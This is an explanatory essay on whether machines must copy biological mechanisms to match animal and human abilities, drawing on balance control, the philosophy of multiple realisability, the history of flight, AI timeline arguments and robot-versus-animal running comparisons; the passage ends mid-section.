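# Must machines copy biology to match animal and human abilities?

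## What is the difference between copying a mechanism and matching an ability?

Engineers have long built machines to do things that animals and people do, such as fly, walk, grasp objects, see and hold a conversation. Some closely imitate how animals or people do these things. Many others get a similar result by means that no animal has, as aeroplanes do with fixed wings and engines. Roboticists, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind disagree about whether good enough engineering of this second kind can reproduce every ability. Some abilities may depend on the particular way living bodies and brains produce them, in which case a machine would need the same arrangement, or something close to it, to match them.

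The dispute depends on the difference between capability and mechanism, which are easy to confuse. A system's *capability* is what it can achieve over a stated range of tasks and conditions, however it does so, and its *mechanism* is the parts and processes that produce its behaviour.

The walking robot Ranger shows why the stated range of conditions matters. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, credit Ranger with the farthest walk by a legged robot on one battery charge, 65 kilometres in 31 hours. The usual measure of how efficiently something moves is its *cost of transport*, *E*/(*mgd*), which is the energy it uses (*E*) divided by its weight (mass *m* times gravitational acceleration *g*) times the distance it covers (*d*). Energy and weight times distance are both measured in joules, so the ratio has no units and can be used to compare things as different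 as a beetle and a lorry. A 10-kilogram machine that uses 2,000 joules to go 100 metres has a cost of transport of about 0.2. Ranger's cost of transport was half that of a walking person, but it walked on a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it. Ranger can therefore cover 65 kilometres of level track using less energy for its weight than a person would, but it can't walk across country.

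### Three levels and a balancing body

"The same mechanism" is also ambiguous, because a machine can copy an animal in one respect and not in another. The standard way to separate these respects comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) described three levels at which one can explain a device that processes information. The top level covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The middle level covers how it represents information and the procedure, or algorithm, it follows. The bottom level covers its physical parts. A child who adds two numbers from right to left and carries a digit may be following the same procedure as a shop's cash register, though the two have nothing physical in common. Marr also gave the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which played noughts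 and crosses using the standard procedure that cannot lose.

Keeping a body upright illustrates all three levels, starting with the problem to be solved. A standing body is top-heavy and behaves roughly like a rod hinged at the ankle. When it leans by a small angle *θ*, gravity tips it further with a turning force of *mghθ*, where *h* is the height of the centre of mass above the ankle. To stay up, the body must produce a large enough opposite turning force at the ankle, soon enough to stop the fall. This description does not involve muscle, and the same equation applies to a robot of the same shape and weight.

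Next comes the rule that sets the correction. Zelei, Milton and colleagues (2021), in *Response to perturbation during quiet standing resembles delayed state feedback*, tipped ten volunteers forwards or backwards by suddenly releasing a weight, twenty times each. The volunteers leaned by nearly four degrees on average, and typically came back upright without swinging past the vertical. A short formula fitted the recoveries:

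corrective turning force at time *t* = *P* × *θ*(*t* − *τ*) + *D* × *ω*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *ω* is the speed of the lean, *P* and *D* set how strongly the body responds to angle and to speed, and *τ* is the delay before a response arrives, which averaged 157 milliseconds. The volunteers' values of *P* and *D* were slightly higher than those that would have brought them upright fastest, apparently for good reason. For one volunteer, a 10% error in the fastest settings could slow the rate of recovery by more than a third, while the same error near the settings that volunteer actually used slowed it by about 8%. Zelei and colleagues conclude that people give up a little speed in balancing to better tolerate imprecise senses, though the statistical evidence against the fastest settings was weak for some volunteers.

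The third level is the physical parts, which are calf muscles, nerves and the balance organs of the inner ear in a person, and actuators, wires and electronic sensors in a robot. Marr called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely". In balance, the parts affect the choice of rule because nerves and muscles cause a delay, and the longer the delay, the narrower the range of *P* and *D* that keeps the body standing. A robot with quicker signals has more rules to choose from, but many rules remain possible even for a human body. *A Model of Postural Control in Quiet Standing* compares four candidates, two that correct the lean continuously and two that correct it intermittently, and researchers still argue over which kind people use.

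Researchers can use robots to vary one level at a time. In *Human-Derived Disturbance Estimation and Compensation (DEC) Method*, Lippi and Mergner (2017) took a rule from experiments on human balance and ran it in a humanoid robot, Lucy Posturob. The robot uses the rule to estimate four kinds of disturbance (a tilting floor, a sliding floor, gravity and a push) and adds the force needed to compensate for each. Earlier robots running this rule had responded to a tilting floor much as people do. Researchers also ran the rule on another robot, TORO, to compare it with a controller that relies fully on a model of the robot.

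| Level | Standing person | Lucy Posturob | TORO with model-based control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Stay upright | Stay upright | Stay upright |
| Rule | Delayed correction, exact form disputed | Rule taken from human experiments | Calculation from a model of the robot |
| Parts | Muscles, nerves, inner ear | Artificial parts patterned on human ones | Robot actuators and sensors |

Lucy copies the human rule and, more loosely, the human parts, while TORO under its model-based controller shares little with a person beyond the problem to be solved. Mergner and Lippi (2018), in *Posture Control*, point out that the pieces of the human solution work together, though they do not claim that it is the only solution or the best. People cope with slow nerves by correcting gently, which makes the joints soft, and soft joints often save energy. Each piece may be mediocre alone, and an engineer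 who borrows one without the rest could easily get its drawback without the benefit.

### Can different mechanisms perform one function?

*Multiple realisability* is the thesis that different physical mechanisms can carry out the same function. It entered the philosophy of mind through an argument about pain. In the 1960s a number of philosophers held that each mental state is identical to a physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, an essay first published in 1967, argued that a defender of this theory would have to find one physical-chemical state that occurs in the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced such a state, since octopus and mammal eyes had evolved nearly identical structures from different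 kinds of cells. But the theory covered every mental state, so it would be false if an octopus and a mammal shared even one, such as hunger, with different brain chemistry behind it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case existed.

Putnam himself proposed that pain is a *functional state*. An organism could be described by a table that gives, for each of its inner states and each set of sensory inputs, the probability of every possible next state and movement. Being in pain means occupying a certain position in a table of the right kind, whatever the organism is made of. Putnam added that similar behaviour in two systems is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation, but a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details, a point that applies directly to machines.

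The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises: distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds, and a mental kind of that sort cannot be identical to any one of its physical realisers. The conclusion follows, so a critic has to reject a premise. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, dispute the first. They argue that human hunger and octopus hunger count as one state only if "hunger" means something as coarse as a tendency to seek food. The two states differ once the description includes what food the animal seeks, how it looks for it and under what conditions. On their account, Putnam's followers found one mental state with many physical bases because they described minds coarsely and brains finely. When both are described in equal detail, the mismatch mostly disappears. Bechtel and Mundale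 add that neuroscientists already rely on similarities between species. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann drew on 55 species when mapping the cortex, and much of what researchers believe about human vision comes from macaques. Such comparisons would be a poor method if each species' brain carried out the same functions in a different way.

The encyclopedia gives two further criticisms that support the same conclusion. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro observed that steel and aluminium corkscrews don't count as different ways of pulling a cork, since the metal makes no difference to how they pull. He argued that when two devices do work in importantly different ways, little of interest will be true of both. We learn little, for example, from a law that all mousetraps catch mice. Mark Couch re-examined the octopus eye and found it less like a mammal's than Putnam had supposed. The pigments, retina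 and way of focusing all differ. The two eyes also respond to different light and have different reaction times, so their functions match only approximately.

I don't think these objections defeat the thesis, though they change how one should use it.

 

*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that the relevant evidence comes from traits that evolved independently, not from traits inherited from a common ancestor. Machines are more independent still, since they share no ancestor with animals, though their designers may have borrowed ideas from biology. To compare abilities and mechanisms at the same level of detail, we can describe the ability in detail before looking at the mechanism. Even a lamp post fits the description "can stand up", but far fewer things fit "recovers from a four-degree tip on a moving floor, with imprecise sensors". If the description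 is detailed enough to include the 157-millisecond delay, only something very like a human body will fit, and the claim that machines must copy biology becomes true but nearly uninformative.

Alan Turing met a version of this difficulty in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing raised the objection that a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". A person pretending to be a machine would also fail, because their arithmetic would be too slow and inaccurate. Turing called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. A machine that fails may therefore still be able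 to think, although passing counts in its favour.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets an answer that is off by a hundred. Whether the error was a slip or a joke, the example shows the difference between having an ability and imitating someone who has it. A machine that gave the correct sum at once would be better at addition but less convincing as an imitation of a person. Turing gave little weight to resemblance in physical parts. Brains and modern computers both use electricity, but Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, which used wheels and cards, was in principle equivalent to an electronic computer, so the electricity cannot matter much.

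### Shortcuts and the constraints on animals

A *shortcut* is a resource or design that a machine uses but an animal doing the same task lacks. Some writers call it a "cheat", though that word only makes sense once someone has set rules for the comparison. There are four kinds: energy from outside, specialised hardware, a prepared environment with human helpers, and a different architecture or training method.

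Energy from outside includes a fresh battery mid-run. Animals also refuel, but slowly. Burden and colleagues report that the rate at which people can take in energy limits a 100-day run to about 40 kilometres a day. At the rate petrol flows into a tank, a person would take in a day's energy in a fraction of a second. Specialised hardware includes liquid-cooled motors, laser rangefinders and carbon fibre, which is at least three times as stiff as bone for its density. A prepared environment may be Ranger's smooth track, a course engineers have mapped beforehand, or a room with cameras on the walls and people ready to pick the robot up.

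A *neural network* is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network's outputs improve. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error in which actions that earn reward become more likely. For example, a balancing robot might earn a point for every second it stays up. *How the brain can be trained to achieve an intermittent control strategy* applies reinforcement learning to a model of human standing. In *simulation training*, a machine learns its control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, in a simulated world before engineers use it on the real machine. Simulated falls cause no damage, and, unlike a foal, the machine can practise as thousands of copies at once.

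These methods draw partly on biology. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) traces an important family of image-processing networks to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, and reinforcement learning to studies of animal behaviour. But much of the brain was not copied. Large language models process sequences without the looping circuits that brains use, and they run on reliable digital chips, whereas a connection between two nerve cells may pass on only one message in ten.

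Some shortcuts, such as carbon fibre, are part of the robot and go wherever it goes. Others, such as a battery swap, a mapped course or a camera on the wall, are *outside support*, meaning help that comes from beyond the machine's body during the task. The robot has the capability this support makes possible only where the support is available. People rely on outside support too, as when exceptional athletes, who can refuel on the way, run hundreds of kilometres over several days. A fair comparison therefore has to state what help each side had.

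A comparison of animals and machines also has to account for the demands that only animals must meet. An animal must grow from a single cell, find and digest its food, heal its own injuries and contain everything it needs to reproduce, whereas a factory builds a robot and a technician repairs it. Burden and colleagues find it galling that animals still run better despite these burdens. Some of the burdens are also abilities. A horse can run throughout its growth from birth to adulthood, while its mass increases twentyfold. Many lizards can shed their tails, and many insects their legs, to distract a predator, and carry on afterwards. Growth also allows brains to form many connections. Marr noted that nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can have some 10,000 times as many connections as cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic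 gates.

### Three positions

One view is that copying is necessary because some abilities come only from the biological mechanism or a near replica, and a machine built differently will fail once the range of conditions is wide enough. Another is that copying is unnecessary because any mechanism that meets the demands of the task will do. A third is that the machine and the animal must share only the underlying principles, which engineers can implement with any suitable parts.

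Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, give a clear example of such a principle, in which two components each suppress the other. Over a wide range of conditions, they form a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal falls much lower. Biologists find this switch in the control of genes, but its behaviour comes from the pattern of connections, so other parts connected in the same way would produce it too. Zador and colleagues want to build AI on such principles, and they say that the greatest challenge includes working out which details of the brain engineers can ignore. The problem of grain arises again here, because any two systems that do the same job share a principle if it is described loosely enough. The third position is therefore definite only when its defenders name the principle before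 the machine succeeds.

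## What does the history of flight show?

Aeroplanes fly faster and farther than any bird and carry far more, without feathers, muscles or flapping, so people who doubt that machines must copy biology usually cite them. The inventors of the aeroplane still borrowed a good deal from birds, and they took about a century to learn which features they could leave out.

### What the inventors took and what they dropped

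Before 1800, designers of flying machines assumed that one mechanism should both hold the craft up and drive it forward, as a bird's beating wing does. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission credits George Cayley with separating the two jobs. *Lift* is the upward force that balances a craft's weight, and *thrust* is the forward force that overcomes drag, or air resistance. Cayley's design of 1799, which Monash University's *Sir George Cayley Bt.* calls the first recorded drawing of an aeroplane, had fixed wings for lift, a movable tail for control and rows of "flappers" that provided only thrust.

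Ten years later, in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809), Cayley defined the whole problem as driving a surface through the air with enough power that the air's resistance holds up a given weight. He began with large birds that skim along with their wings held still. Air meeting a slightly tilted wing pushes at right angles to it, so most of the push is upward, but a small backward part gradually slows the bird. An equal forward force keeps the bird or machine up, whether it comes from a muscle, an engine or a cord.

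To find out how much force a machine would need, Cayley whirled a plate one foot square on a five-foot arm and measured the air resistance. He also weighed and measured many birds. A rook has about one square foot of surface for each pound of weight, and it skims at about 34.5 feet per second. He calculated that a man and machine weighing 200 pounds, with 200 square feet of wing tilted at six degrees, would stay up at 35 feet per second if pulled forward with a force of 21 pounds. This takes about 1.3 horsepower, not counting the drag of the pilot and frame. Cayley also took the shape of the wing from birds. The rook got more support than experiments on flat plates suggested, and he thought the hollow underside of its wing might be the reason.

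The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied that curve in much more depth. In 1889 he published his measurements of lift on curved surfaces in a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. He then made about 2,000 glides on wings of his own design. He still planned to use beating wing tips for power. He controlled his gliders by swinging his legs and body to shift his weight, but this method was too weak. In 1896 his glider lost lift and dropped, and he died of his injuries.

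Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, decided that control was the main unsolved problem. Wilbur had noticed that soaring birds seemed to right themselves by twisting their wing tips, which gives one side more lift than the other. The brothers built wings that a pilot could twist with wires, a method called wing warping. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and tested about 200 model wings. Part of the error came from an eighteenth-century figure for air pressure, which implied that a wind of 21 feet per second would push on a one-square-foot plate with a force of one pound. The Wrights' corrected value implies that this force requires about 25.5 feet per second, and Cayley had already measured 23.6 feet per second.

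The Wrights used propellers instead of flapping wings, and designed the propellers as wings that travel in a circle. Their engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. The longest of their Flyer's four flights on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. Later designers also replaced wing warping with hinged flaps on stiff wings.

### Kokotajlo's argument about complexity

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), used this history to attack a common reason for thinking that powerful AI is a long way off. The reasoning goes that the brain has some important property, such as learning from little data, that nobody knows how to build into a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce, so AI with comparable abilities can't be near. The reply has four steps:

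1. Evolution tends to produce designs that are complex, mysterious and efficient, even where a simple and wasteful design would do the job.
2. Suppose that a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for AI that could run companies or design chips. Human brains would still look exactly as they do.
3. The brain's complexity is therefore about as likely if such AI is easy to build as if it is hard.
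4. An observation that is equally likely either way is no evidence for either.

The last step uses ordinary probability theory. Updating the odds between two hypotheses means multiplying those odds by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under each hypothesis. If a complex brain is certain under the "hard" hypothesis and 95% likely under the "easy" one, someone who began at 50% for "easy" should move only to about 49% after observing that the brain is complex.

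The second step needs the most defence, and Kokotajlo gives five reasons for it. Evolved things usually puzzle us even when simpler designs work, and soaring birds puzzled observers up to the Wrights' time. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and make both movement and birth harder, which favours clever modules over a bigger brain. Ten times the learning would mean a much longer childhood, with more chances of being eaten, which favours instincts. Evolution tests millions of individuals anyway, so fine-tuning requires almost nothing extra. Finally, an animal with a blank brain might be very capable and still fail to reproduce, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to give an animal the right goals and add little to its abilities.

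Kokotajlo still accepts that a property of the brain, such as learning from little data, would count against early AI if someone could show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. Aeroplanes never needed a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to take off from rough ground. They did need control, but it was easier to achieve than it looked.

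I find this part of the argument convincing, but it only removes one bad reason for pessimism. It gives no reason for optimism, because the brain would look the same whether or not machines had to copy it to match its abilities.

### Did engine power settle the date?

Kokotajlo's positive argument is based on engines. He guessed that the key variable in flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, then had a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collect historical figures. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. For AI, the corresponding variables would be network size and training length, so AI might reach human level within a few years of matching the human brain in size and a human lifetime in training length. He calls the precedent weak evidence.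 Many engines are also missing from the data, the muscle figure comes from one species, and many of the steam-engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive.

Cayley also chose power relative to weight as the variable in 1809, which adds to the support from the graph. He wrote that flight required only an engine that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle does, and he thought that one burning oil of tar might weigh as little as 50 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

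But there is no fixed amount of power at which flight becomes possible. In level flight,

power needed = weight × speed ÷ lift-to-drag ratio

where the lift-to-drag ratio says how many pounds a wing holds up for each pound of drag. A wing that is twice as good needs half the engine. This supports Kokotajlo's broader claim that more power makes the design problem easier, because a strong engine can make up for a poor wing. It also works the other way round. The Gossamer Albatross, one of the machines in AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), crossed the English Channel on a pilot's pedalling. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, human muscle produces about a tenth as much power for its weight as bird muscle. So matching bird muscle was never strictly necessary, though flying on so little took materials and aerodynamics that nobody had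 in 1903.

A good engine was not enough either. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had one that weighed about 200 pounds and produced roughly 50 horsepower, several times more power per pound than the Wrights' engine. His Aerodrome fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Accounts attribute the failure to the launching gear or the weak frame, not the engine. The Wrights had meanwhile worked out control on their 1902 glider, which had no engine. Kokotajlo could fairly answer that Langley's failure affected who flew first but not the decade in which it happened. Still, his own example of a crude craft that abundant power would make possible, a U-shaped frame with rotors at its tips, relied on a low centre of gravity to keep it steady. A correction in the online version of the essay admits that this doesn't work, and more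 power would not have made the craft stable.

### What planes kept

A different reply is that the same history supports the opposite conclusion. People had flown without copying birds since 1783, first in balloons, which float because they weigh less than the air they push aside, and later in airships, which added engines. But to fly fast in a machine heavier than air, they borrowed the wing. On this view, a plane is much more like a bird than like a blimp. Artificial neural networks likewise resemble brains more than they resemble the hand-written search programs that once dominated computer chess, and the biological details they leave out may matter as little to them as feathers do to a plane.

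For flight, the resemblance is exact enough to calculate. The physicist David MacKay, in a chapter called *Planes II*, starts from the fact that a wing stays up by throwing air downwards. A slow flyer meets less air each second and has to throw it down harder, so the force needed for lift falls as speed rises. Ordinary drag rises with speed. The total is smallest where the two are equal, and at that speed

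thrust needed = √(*c* × *f*) × weight

where *c* is the drag coefficient, a measure of how badly streamlined the body is, and *f* is the body's frontal area divided by the square of its wingspan. Nothing in the formula depends on feathers or metal. With the figures for a Boeing 747, the model gives a best speed of 540 miles per hour, against a true cruising speed of 560. With those for an albatross it gives 32, and real albatrosses fly at 30 to 55.

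This is good evidence that birds and planes share a principle. Cayley had named it 94 years before the Wrights flew, so it was not identified in hindsight. It is weaker evidence that engineers had to learn the principle from biology. Birds showed that winged flight was possible and gave Cayley his first numbers. But any heavier-than-air craft held up by wings has to push air downwards, and experiments with plates and kites might have led to the same wing.

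MacKay's equation predicts the speeds of both an albatross and a jumbo jet from a few measurements. No comparable equation predicts the abilities of both a brain and a neural network, so it is hard to tell whether a feature of the brain that networks leave out is essential, as wings are to flight, or dispensable, as feathers are.

### A godwit and an airliner

The bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flies from Alaska to New Zealand without stopping. Hedenström's *Extreme Endurance Migration* (2010) gives the distance as 11,000 kilometres and the weight of the fuel, mostly fat, as 1.21 times that of the rest of the bird. A long-range airliner is a fair comparison. The A350-900ULR has a maximum take-off weight of 280 tonnes and a range of up to 9,700 nautical miles (17,960 kilometres), according to Airbus' *Ultra Long Range A350 XWB goes the distance* (2018). Bjorn Fehrm of Leeham News puts its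 fuel at 165,000 litres, or about 132 tonnes.

Both get lighter as they burn fuel, so the cost of transport has to allow for falling weight:

cost of transport = (*C*/*g*) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight) ÷ distance

Here *C* is the energy in a kilogram of fuel and ln is the natural logarithm. *Planes II* gives about 40 million joules per kilogram for both fat and jet fuel, which makes *C*/*g* about 4,000 kilometres. The calculation is 4,000 × ln(2.21) ÷ 11,000 for the godwit and 4,000 × ln(280 ÷ 148) ÷ 17,960 for the airliner.

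| | Bar-tailed godwit | A350-900ULR |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop distance | 11,000 km | 17,960 km |
| Fuel as a share of starting weight | 55% | 47% |
| Cost of transport | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The airliner uses about half as much energy as the godwit to move each kilogram, and it flies many times faster. Its figure is close to the 0.15 that MacKay's model gives for planes in general. The figures for the airliner and the godwit are both probably a little high, because the airliner would land with some fuel in reserve and part of what the godwit burns is protein, which holds less energy than fat. *Extreme endurance flights by landbirds crossing the Pacific Ocean*, which reports the satellite tracking of these birds, describes the route as wind-assisted, and a tailwind makes any flyer look more efficient than it is.

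The comparison's larger omission is that the airliner has to carry passengers, while the godwit only has to move itself. Fehrm gives about 170 passengers for this version of the plane. At 100 kilograms each with luggage, they make up 6% of the take-off weight, and the cost of transport is about 1.8 if only their weight is counted. The comparison also leaves out the oil wells, refineries and airports that the plane depends on, whereas the godwit finds its own food on a mudflat.

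The result also depends on the choice of bird. AI Impacts compared two animals with nine machines, and its figures convert to a cost of transport of 0.03 to 0.07 for a wandering albatross, 0.12 to 0.26 for a Boeing 747 and 1.7 to 4.6 for the Wright Flyer. The albatross is easily the most efficient of the three, but it takes much of its energy from the wind, which the comparison doesn't count. If we ignore weight and compare only distance per unit of energy, the monarch butterfly beats the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic, by a factor of at least 3,000. *Flights of wonder*, the project's summary, says that "Evolution mostly won". I would put more weight on the Wright Flyer's figure. The plane was far less efficient than an albatross and probably less efficient than a butterfly, but it could carry a person, which neither animal can do.

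Machines can fly much farther than animals. Steve Fossett flew 41,467 kilometres without landing, in a plane that *Planes II* says was 83% fuel at take-off. He had already done this when Hedenström wrote that the godwit's journey far outstripped any man-made flying device. The longest animal flight on record, according to USGS's *Juvenile bar-tailed godwit "B6" Sets World Record*, is 8,425 miles (13,560 kilometres) in 11 days, by a four-month-old godwit. CAPA's *Airbus confirms new record for longest commercial airliner flight with Qantas A350* reports that an A350-1000ULR set the airliner record in July 2026, covering 12,503 nautical miles (about 23,160 kilometres) on a test flight.

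### Perching, insect-sized flight and refuelling

Aircraft do worse than birds at manoeuvres that airlines don't need, such as landing on a branch. To do this, a bird tilts its wings steeply, loses most of its speed within a few body lengths and grips the branch before it falls. An ordinary aeroplane would lose lift and control if it tried this, so it uses a runway. Robots that can perch have tended to copy the way birds grip. In 2021 a Stanford group fitted a four-rotor drone with legs and gripping feet modelled on a peregrine falcon's, and it landed on tree branches. The following year Raphael Zufferey and colleagues got a 700-gram flapping robot to perch using a claw. These robots can perch under test conditions, but wild birds perch all day, in gusts and on unfamiliar twigs.

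At the scale of an insect, air behaves as if it were thicker, and friction wastes more of a tiny electric motor's output. Many engineers working at this scale have gone back to flapping wings, driven by materials that bend or stretch when a voltage is applied. In 2019 a Harvard team flew a four-winged robot of about a quarter of a gram with no power cord, but only for a moment and under lamps brighter than sunlight. In 2025 a heavier robot from MIT hovered for 1,000 seconds, powered through a wire and tracked by cameras in the room. Flapping isn't the only method, since a Berkeley group flew a 21-milligram spinning robot the same year, but an external magnetic field supplied all its power. All three robots relied on outside equipment that a fly doesn't need.

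The comparison is more mixed for refuelling. The solar-powered Zephyr, an unmanned aircraft with very long wings, held the endurance record at 82 hours when Hedenström wrote, and by 2022 it had stayed up for 64 days. It collects solar energy as it flies, which a godwit cannot do. In 2024 researchers in Denmark demonstrated a drone that clamps itself to a power line, recharges and flies on. This resembles a bird perching to feed, but it works only where there are power lines. Hedenström also describes how the godwit shrinks its digestive organs before it leaves and burns some of its flight muscle on the way.

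Aircraft as a group outdo birds at most of what people want from flight, but no single aircraft has a crow's range of abilities. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* satirises AI sceptics through a narrator who dismisses aircraft as "incredibly specialized" and considers birds the only general flyers. The narrator is right that aircraft are specialised, but they changed the world anyway. Engineers still take ideas from birds. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025) reviews features, such as the fine ridges on feathers, that might reduce drag on aircraft.

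### Is flight a fair example?

People may cite flight so often because they succeeded in building flying machines. Kokotajlo acknowledges this problem and says he would like a more thorough study of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. Flight is also likely to be one of the easier cases. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so there seem to be many ways to achieve it, while human-like intelligence has appeared only once.

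Unlike flight, self-reproduction is an ability that machines have not yet matched. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to copy itself: a description of its own design, a part that builds whatever the description specifies, and a part that copies the description for the offspring. Biologists later found that cells work in much the same way, with DNA as the description. Nearly 80 years after von Neumann's work, no machine can build a complete copy of itself from raw materials, which a bacterium can do in under an hour.

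Weak demand explains some of this, because factories already make machines cheaply and few customers want one that reproduces itself. But self-reproduction is also a different kind of problem from flight. An inventor with a poor wing could wait for a stronger engine, and engines kept improving because people wanted them for trains, ships and cars. Nothing comparable helps with self-reproduction, since a machine that can make 99% of its own parts still cannot copy itself. The argument from engine power applies to AI only if larger networks and longer training can make up for a poor design, as a stronger engine can for a poor wing.

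## Why did robots with better parts run worse than animals?

By 2024, engineers had motors that outperformed muscle, struts stiffer than bone and cables that carried signals faster than nerves, yet robots still ran worse than animals of every size. Burden and colleagues, a team of five engineers and biologists, gave the most thorough explanation after comparing robots and animals part by part. Their review describes the field as of 2024. Two years later, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon faster than the human world record (Fortune, 2026).

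### How large was the gap?

Burden and colleagues judge a runner by its range, agility and robustness. Range is how far it can go on its own in a particular environment. Agility is how well it can reach and cross the surfaces around it, which includes speed, jumping and turning. Robustness is how well it keeps its range and agility when its body or surroundings change. They use "running" to mean any movement on legs, including walking.

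They put animals ahead on all three. The best robots came close to the speed of similar-sized animals on regular ground but fell further behind on uneven or soft ground. A rhinoceros beetle can carry 30 times its own weight without tiring, while a robot with a heavy load or a damaged leg loses much of its range and agility. The chart summarizing these comparisons has no numerical scale. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, an informal commentary, Burden explains that existing measures of agility and robustness were too narrow, and that the group did not want to start arguments by ranking colleagues' robots. The overall gap is therefore an expert judgement, though few roboticists would have disputed it in 2024.

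Range is the easiest of the three to measure, and the review has two mistakes about it. By 2024, Ranger's 65 kilometres was no longer the farthest walk by a legged robot on one charge. *Quadruped robot made in China walks over 134 km* (Swatman, 2015) reports that Xingzhe No.1 set a Guinness World Record by walking more than twice as far, in 1,405 laps of an indoor track. Ranger's cost of transport was also not half that of a walking person. Its builders measured 0.28 on the long walk, against about 0.3 for a person, and reached 0.19 only in later tests (Bhounsule, Cortell and colleagues, 2013, *Low-bandwidth reflex-based control for lower power walking*). Neither mistake affects the comparison on rough ground, because both robots walked on level tracks.

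### Comparing the parts

To find out whether better parts explained the animals' lead, Burden and colleagues divided runners into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors that move the limbs), sensing and control. They took figures for each from published work and adjusted them for weight or size. They counted only technologies already used in runners, which ruled out spider silk and nuclear reactors. They say this is not a true meta-analysis, which would combine the results of many studies statistically, because they found no principled way to average such different organisms and machines. Most of the figures come from measurements, but the researchers chose which animals and devices represented each side.

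The table gives some figures from *Supplementary Materials for Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, 2024), with a few converted to simpler units.

| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Stored energy, kWh per kg | 6.7 (fat) | 2.7 (petrol), 0.2 (battery) |
| Power | Delivered power, kW per kg | 1.2 | 0.2 (petrol engine), 10.9 (battery) |
| Frame | Stiffness for density | 1 (bone) | 7.3 (carbon fibre) |
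| Frame | Strength for density | 1 (bone) | 6.1 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque, N·m per kg | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Actuation | Power, W per kg | 50–350 | 1,000–10,000 (no gears), 94–426 (geared) |
| Sensing | Smallest detectable stretch | 1 part in 100,000 | 1 part in 100 billion |
| Control | Signal time along a 1 m leg | 8.3 ms | 0.1 ms or less |
| Control | Connections between neurons | 10 billion (cockroach) | 256 million (largest chip) |

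Stored energy is the animals' clearest advantage. Burden and colleagues say fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy as a battery of the same weight, though the figures in their supplement give about 33 times. Neither ratio counts the energy lost in producing movement. Muscle turns roughly 30% of its energy into work and a good motor more than 90%, so a kilogram of fat does only about ten times the work of a kilogram of battery. Counting muscle's losses also removes most of fat's lead over petrol, because the petrol figure already allows for the engine's losses.

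Per kilogram, batteries can release energy about nine times as fast as metabolism, even though the animal figure counts only the weight of the mitochondria, the parts of cells that burn fuel. But if a full charge takes an hour, as the supplement assumes, a battery takes in energy more slowly per kilogram than the human gut does. A robot can avoid the wait with outside support, such as battery swaps. Gizmodo's *Chinese Robot Sets Guinness World Record With 66-Mile Walk* describes a humanoid that covered 106 kilometres this way in November 2025.

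**Frame.** Carbon fibre is much stiffer and stronger than bone or insect shell. Tendon stores more energy per kilogram than carbon fibre when stretched, which helps an animal bounce from step to step, but natural rubber stores about 60 times as much as tendon. Bone's fine internal structure helps stop cracks from spreading, an advantage these measures don't include.

**Actuation.** Burden and colleagues report that motors produce at least ten times as much power per kilogram as muscle. This figure applies to motors without gears. Such motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so designers often add gears to exchange speed for torque. Gears add weight and make a joint hard to push backwards. A running robot's legs need to give a little when its feet hit the ground, because the impact happens too fast for a controller to respond. One solution is to put a spring between the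 gears and the joint.

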